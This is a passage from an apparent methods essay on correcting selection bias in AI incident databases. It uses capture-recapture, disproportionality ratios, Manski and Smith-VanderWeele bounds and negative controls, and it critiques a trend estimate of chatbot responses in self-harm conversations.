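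The correction makes the apparent protection doubtful, but the interval is too wide to show what the true effect was. The new hazard ratio also measures something slightly different from the original, because it partly reflects who got infected: the admission probabilities refer to all adults, most of whom had not caught the virus. The result agrees with earlier studies, which the researchers find encouraging, but one of those studies supplied the weights, so the agreement is not fully independent.

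An analyst could estimate recording probabilities from an audit. Suppose auditors find 100 failures of one kind in a random sample of a company's logs, and three of them are in the database. The recording probability is about 3%, but with only three matches it could be from 0.6% to 8.5%. Using this estimate for other companies would also require assuming that their failures are equally likely to become public.

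### Capture-recapture

The overlap between two databases can give an estimate of how many failures both have missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many animals in a second catch have a mark. If half of them do, the first catch probably included about half the population. For two incident databases,

estimated total = (failures in database 1 × failures in database 2) / failures in both

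If there are 10,000 failures and two databases each independently record half of them, each database has 5,000 and 2,500 appear in both. The estimated total is 5,000 × 5,000 / 2,500 = 10,000, which is correct.

Now suppose that only 1,000 of the failures are newsworthy. Each database catches half of those and 1% of the rest.

| | All failures | Database 1 | Database 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
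| Newsworthy | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Other | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 590 | 251 |

The estimate is now 590 × 590 / 251, or about 1,400. A failure in one database is probably newsworthy, so it has a 43% chance of being in the other, compared with 6% for failures in general. The large overlap makes both databases look far more complete than they are.

Applying the formula to each row separately would give the right totals, 1,000 and 9,000. But the expected overlap for the second estimate is 0.9 failures, so about 40% of the time there would be no overlap and therefore no estimate.

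The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the press, so an estimate from their overlap would probably be too low. It could still serve as a rough lower bound, and a better one than a count of the different failures recorded, such as the 929 in the two invented databases. But entries have to be matched correctly, because the estimate doubles if an analyst misses half the pairs of entries that describe the same failure.

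With more than two sources, researchers can allow for some dependence between them. Zens and Sigman (2026) did this for deaths at sea in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They recorded which of four kinds of source had reported each of 1,562 fatal incidents from 2014 to 2025: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, or the media. Their model sorts incidents into hidden types, each with its own chance of being reported by each kind of source and its own pattern of deaths. A large shipwreck might be reported by every kind of source, while a sinking dinghy might be known only from survivors. They assume that sources report independently within each type.

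The model estimates that the records contain 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share is higher for deaths because larger incidents were more likely to be reported. These intervals depend on the model. All four lists also come from one database, whose staff may not have noted every source that reported an incident.

More sources might not solve the problem in the invented example. With a third database like the other two, about 265 of the less newsworthy failures would appear in exactly one database. That number could come from a hidden group of 9,000 failures with a 1% chance of entering each database, or from a group of about 1,100 with a 10% chance. In either case, around 380 to 400 failures would appear in exactly two databases. The two cases would differ by only about 27 failures in that count, which could easily be due to chance, so the analyst could hardly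 tell whether thousands of failures were missing.

### Comparing shares of failure types

Drug regulators have long had a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows how many they leave out. Regulators therefore look for drugs with an unusually large *share* of reports about one side effect. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the usual calculations, which start from four counts:

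| Reports | Side effect of interest | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

reporting odds ratio = (a / c) / (b / d)

proportional reporting ratio = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

A common rule flags a drug for investigation if there are at least three reports and the lower limit of the 95% interval is above 1. A third measure, the *information component*, is the base-2 logarithm of lift, which Palit and colleagues calculated for pairs of features in crash reports.

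The same *disproportionality analysis* could compare AI products. Suppose a fifth of the failures of an assistant called X are privacy leaks, compared with a tenth for other products. Suppose also that any failure of X is five times as likely as the same kind of failure in other products to be recorded, and that leaks are twice as likely as other failures to be recorded.

| | All leaks | All other failures | Recorded leaks | Recorded other failures |
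|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 200 | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| Other products | 1,000 | 9,000 | 40 | 180 |

The odds ratio is 2.25 both in reality and in the records because the effects of product and failure type on recording multiply, so they cancel. The proportional reporting ratio is slightly off, at 1.8 instead of 2, because it compares percentages.

The comparison fails when recording depends on a particular combination of product and failure type. If a newspaper reports a leak at X, other users of X may check whether their own data leaked. If this triples the recorded leaks at X to 120 and changes nothing else, the odds ratio also triples, to 6.75. This happens with drug reports too. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage, lawsuits and regulatory action among the influences on reporting rates.

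Even with perfect recording, leaks can make up a large share of a product's failures without happening at a high rate. If X's developer halved the number of other failures, the reporting odds ratio for leaks would rise from 2.25 to 4.5, although X had become safer and leaked no more often.

For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat a disproportionate share as grounds for reading the individual reports, not as a measure of risk. They object that many published studies use such ratios to claim that a drug causes harm or to rank drugs by safety. Used as they recommend, the method would suit AI incident databases quite well, because it needs no usage data and can direct investigators to cases they might otherwise overlook.

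### Trying a range of recording probabilities

An analyst who can't estimate the recording probabilities can try many values and see which would change the conclusion. For each set of values, the analyst divides the odds ratio in the records by the selection bias factor to get a possible true odds ratio. Griffith and colleagues did this for the report on smoking and COVID-19, and they offer an online tool for it.

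Suppose an analyst has found the odds ratio of 0.09 from the earlier example and considers two sets of ranges plausible:

| | Loose ranges | Narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Recording probability with both features | 20% to 60% | 30% to 40% |
| With either feature alone | 10% to 30% | 18% to 22% |
| With neither | 0.5% to 5% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Possible true odds ratio | 0.03 to 8.1 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

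With the loose ranges, an analyst can learn almost nothing from the records about the true odds ratio. The narrow ranges rule out a strong association in either direction, but to use them the analyst must know the smallest probability to within a fifth of its value. Few people could claim that precision for AI failures without an audit.

### Bounds on the missing failures

Srivastava and Sah suggest a more cautious method for the AI Incident Database, called *Manski's bounds* after the economist Charles Manski, who devised it. The analyst makes no assumption about the missing cases and calculates the result twice, first as if none of them had the feature and then as if all of them did.

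In the invented population, the database contains 4,320 of the 20,000 failures at well-known companies, and 720 of these are severe. If all the missing failures were minor, 3.6% of the total would be severe, and if they were all severe, 82% would be. For lesser-known companies, the bounds are 2% and 99%. The true share, 10% in both groups, lies within the bounds, but the analyst can't tell from them which group has the larger share.

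The gap between the bounds equals the proportion of failures that are missing, so the method is useful if a register misses 5% of cases but nearly useless if it misses 95%. The method also requires the total number of failures, which is unknown for most kinds of AI system. Griffith and colleagues describe a compromise by Aronow and Lee, in which the analyst assumes only that each case's chance of entering the sample lies between two chosen limits.

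### Smith and VanderWeele's bound

A different approach is to ask how strong selection would have to be to explain a result. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, consider a hidden characteristic U that is related both to the outcome and to inclusion in the study. They prove that selection can't inflate a risk ratio by more than

(a₁ × b₁) / (a₁ + b₁ − 1) × (a₀ × b₀) / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)

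Here a₁ is the largest factor by which the risk of the outcome differs between values of U among exposed people, and a₀ is the same factor among unexposed people. The other two numbers describe selection. Among exposed people, b₁ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common in those included than in those excluded. Among unexposed people, b₀ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common in those *excluded* than in those included.

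One of their examples is a Brazilian study that linked the Zika virus in pregnancy to microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. The odds ratio was 73.1, but the study left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Access to medical care might affect both the risk of microcephaly and whether a pregnancy was included. Suppose it changes the risk by a factor of up to 2 (a₁ = a₀ = 2), with b₁ = 1.7 and b₀ = 1.5. The bound is then

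(2 × 1.7 / 2.7) × (2 × 1.5 / 2.5) = 1.51

so selection of this strength could lower the odds ratio to 48.4 at most. To explain the whole association, all four numbers would have to be about 16.6, or some would have to be even larger. Selection is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the link.

The general formula assumes that the outcome doesn't affect inclusion once exposure and U are known. This assumption doesn't hold when reporters look for severe failures. Smith and VanderWeele also cover studies in which U *is* the reason for inclusion, such as the oestrogen study limited to women who had had a surgical examination or removal of the womb. They use odds ratios of 2.30 for that study and 11.98 for the conventional comparison, both higher than the figures Sackett gives. For selection to explain the gap, cancer would have to be at least 5.2 times as common among non-users of oestrogen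 who had had the procedure as among non-users who had not. This is plausible because doctors perform the procedure on women who may have cancer.

The same reasoning works for an incident database. In the invented records, 69% of failures at lesser-known companies are severe, against 17% at well-known ones, a ratio of 4.1. Suppose that recorded failures are more often severe than unrecorded ones at both kinds of company. Selection can then explain the whole difference only if recorded failures at lesser-known companies are severe at least 4.1 times as often as unrecorded ones there, which means that at most 17% of the unrecorded failures are severe. The analyst doesn't know that the true figure is 8%, but could check a modest sample of those companies' failures to see whether the share of unrecorded failures that are severe is below 17%.

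This method differs from the better-known *E-value*, which concerns confounding. For a risk ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). It measures how strongly an unmeasured common cause would have to be related to both exposure and outcome to explain the result. Srivastava and Sah propose the E-value in their discussion of selection bias but define it for confounding. For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 5.4, while each of Smith and VanderWeele's four numbers would have to be only 2.9. An analyst who used 5.4 to rule out selective recording could therefore be too confident. The E-value's formula applies to selection in some special cases, but the numbers then describe different relationships.

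The R package described in *SelectionBias* (2023) calculates Smith and VanderWeele's bound and several others. The bound covers only selection bias, so a result that passes this check may still be confounded. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to selection, confounding and classification errors together.

### Negative controls

An analyst can sometimes test for selective recording by looking for an association that shouldn't exist. Griffith and colleagues recommend *negative controls*, which are factors known to have no influence on the outcome. If such a factor is associated with the outcome in the sample, selection is a likely reason.

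For example, a company's distance from the nearest big newspaper should not affect how severe its AI failures are, at least among companies in the same line of business. If recorded failures near the newspaper are milder, reporters are probably covering minor failures there that they would miss elsewhere. Fame could then affect the records in the same way. But even if distance is unrelated to recorded severity, fame could still distort the records, because reporters may care about famous companies wherever they are.

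A closer control would be a kind of failure unrelated to AI. Suppose the odds ratio between fame and severity is 0.17 for recorded AI failures and 0.2 for website outages reported in the same newspapers. If server logs show that outages are equally severe at famous and obscure companies, selective reporting must have produced the 0.2. Dividing 0.17 by 0.2 gives a corrected odds ratio of 0.85 for the AI failures. This correction assumes that reporters select both kinds of failure in the same way, which is doubtful if they find AI more interesting than outages.

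Griffith and colleagues also suggest checking whether features that should be unrelated are correlated in the sample. Such a correlation is a warning sign, but its size doesn't show how biased the association of interest is. Selective recording can also leave the features uncorrelated, if their effects on the probability that an incident is recorded multiply.

### Do stable biases cancel over time?

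Mengesha and colleagues look at trends instead of estimating absolute numbers. The analyst first defines precisely who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and in which period, then estimates total exposure and total harm for two periods. When exposure rises, the risk is *escalating* if harm per exposure also rises and *mitigating* if it falls. When exposure falls, the risk is *concentrating* if harm per exposure rises and *receding* if it also falls. If the data are too poor, the analyst gives no classification, as happened with cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

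In the case of chatbots and self-harm, estimated exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million conversations while poor responses rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the researchers classify the risk as mitigating. Their argument that stable biases cancel holds only if the measurement stays the same, a condition they state themselves. Their own searches of two incident databases show how badly it can fail. If the estimates of harm are right, dividing the growth in each count by the growth in poor responses shows how much recording changed:

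| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Implied change in recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 | |
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 | × 3.6 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 | × 1.8 |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 | × 5.8 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 | × 1.8 |

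The individual cases are too few to prove anything, but the growth in the OECD's matching entries, many of them duplicates or general articles, is hard to attribute to chance. The counts are even less stable when they measure the harm described in the entries. By that measure, the AI Incident Database went from 2 cases to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two entries each covered many conversations or chatbots. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives general reasons to expect such changes: media attention, regulation, the use of AI products and researchers' tools all change over time.

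Mengesha and colleagues did not use these counts for their main estimates, so readers have to judge the trend by its other inputs. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week, and that the share of poor responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

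An error in the 0.15% would cancel if it were the same in both years. Dividing harm by exposure would also cancel it, because both totals include it. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the shares of poor responses. These come from tests described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which warns that error rates in the tests don't represent ordinary use.

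OpenAI built the test conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. This could make a newer model look like an improvement when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all prompts, independently of each other. If the test uses only prompts on which the first model failed, the first model fails every time and the second fails a tenth of the time, even though they are equally reliable. Because this bias favours the newer model, it doesn't cancel when the two are compared.

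Some evidence suggests that the improvement was nevertheless real. In the tests, the share of self-harm responses that fell short dropped from 23% for the August version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version, a reduction of 61%. OpenAI estimates that the rate in actual use fell by a similar 65%.

The earlier step, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If 52% is right and GPT-4o's share was 60%, the October share was about 29%. A rough reconstruction of the monthly figures then gives a share of just over 40% for all of 2025, instead of 33%.

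The estimates also apply OpenAI's results to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If other companies' chatbots had not improved and handled 40% of the conversations in 2025, the overall share of poor responses would have been about 44%. That share would still have fallen from 60% with either change alone, but it would have fallen less with both.

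The decline would disappear only if the 2024 share were overstated by 1.8 times as much as the 2025 share. That is possible, given how OpenAI chose its test conversations. The conclusion that use grew is much safer, because the number of weekly users rose about sevenfold over the two years.
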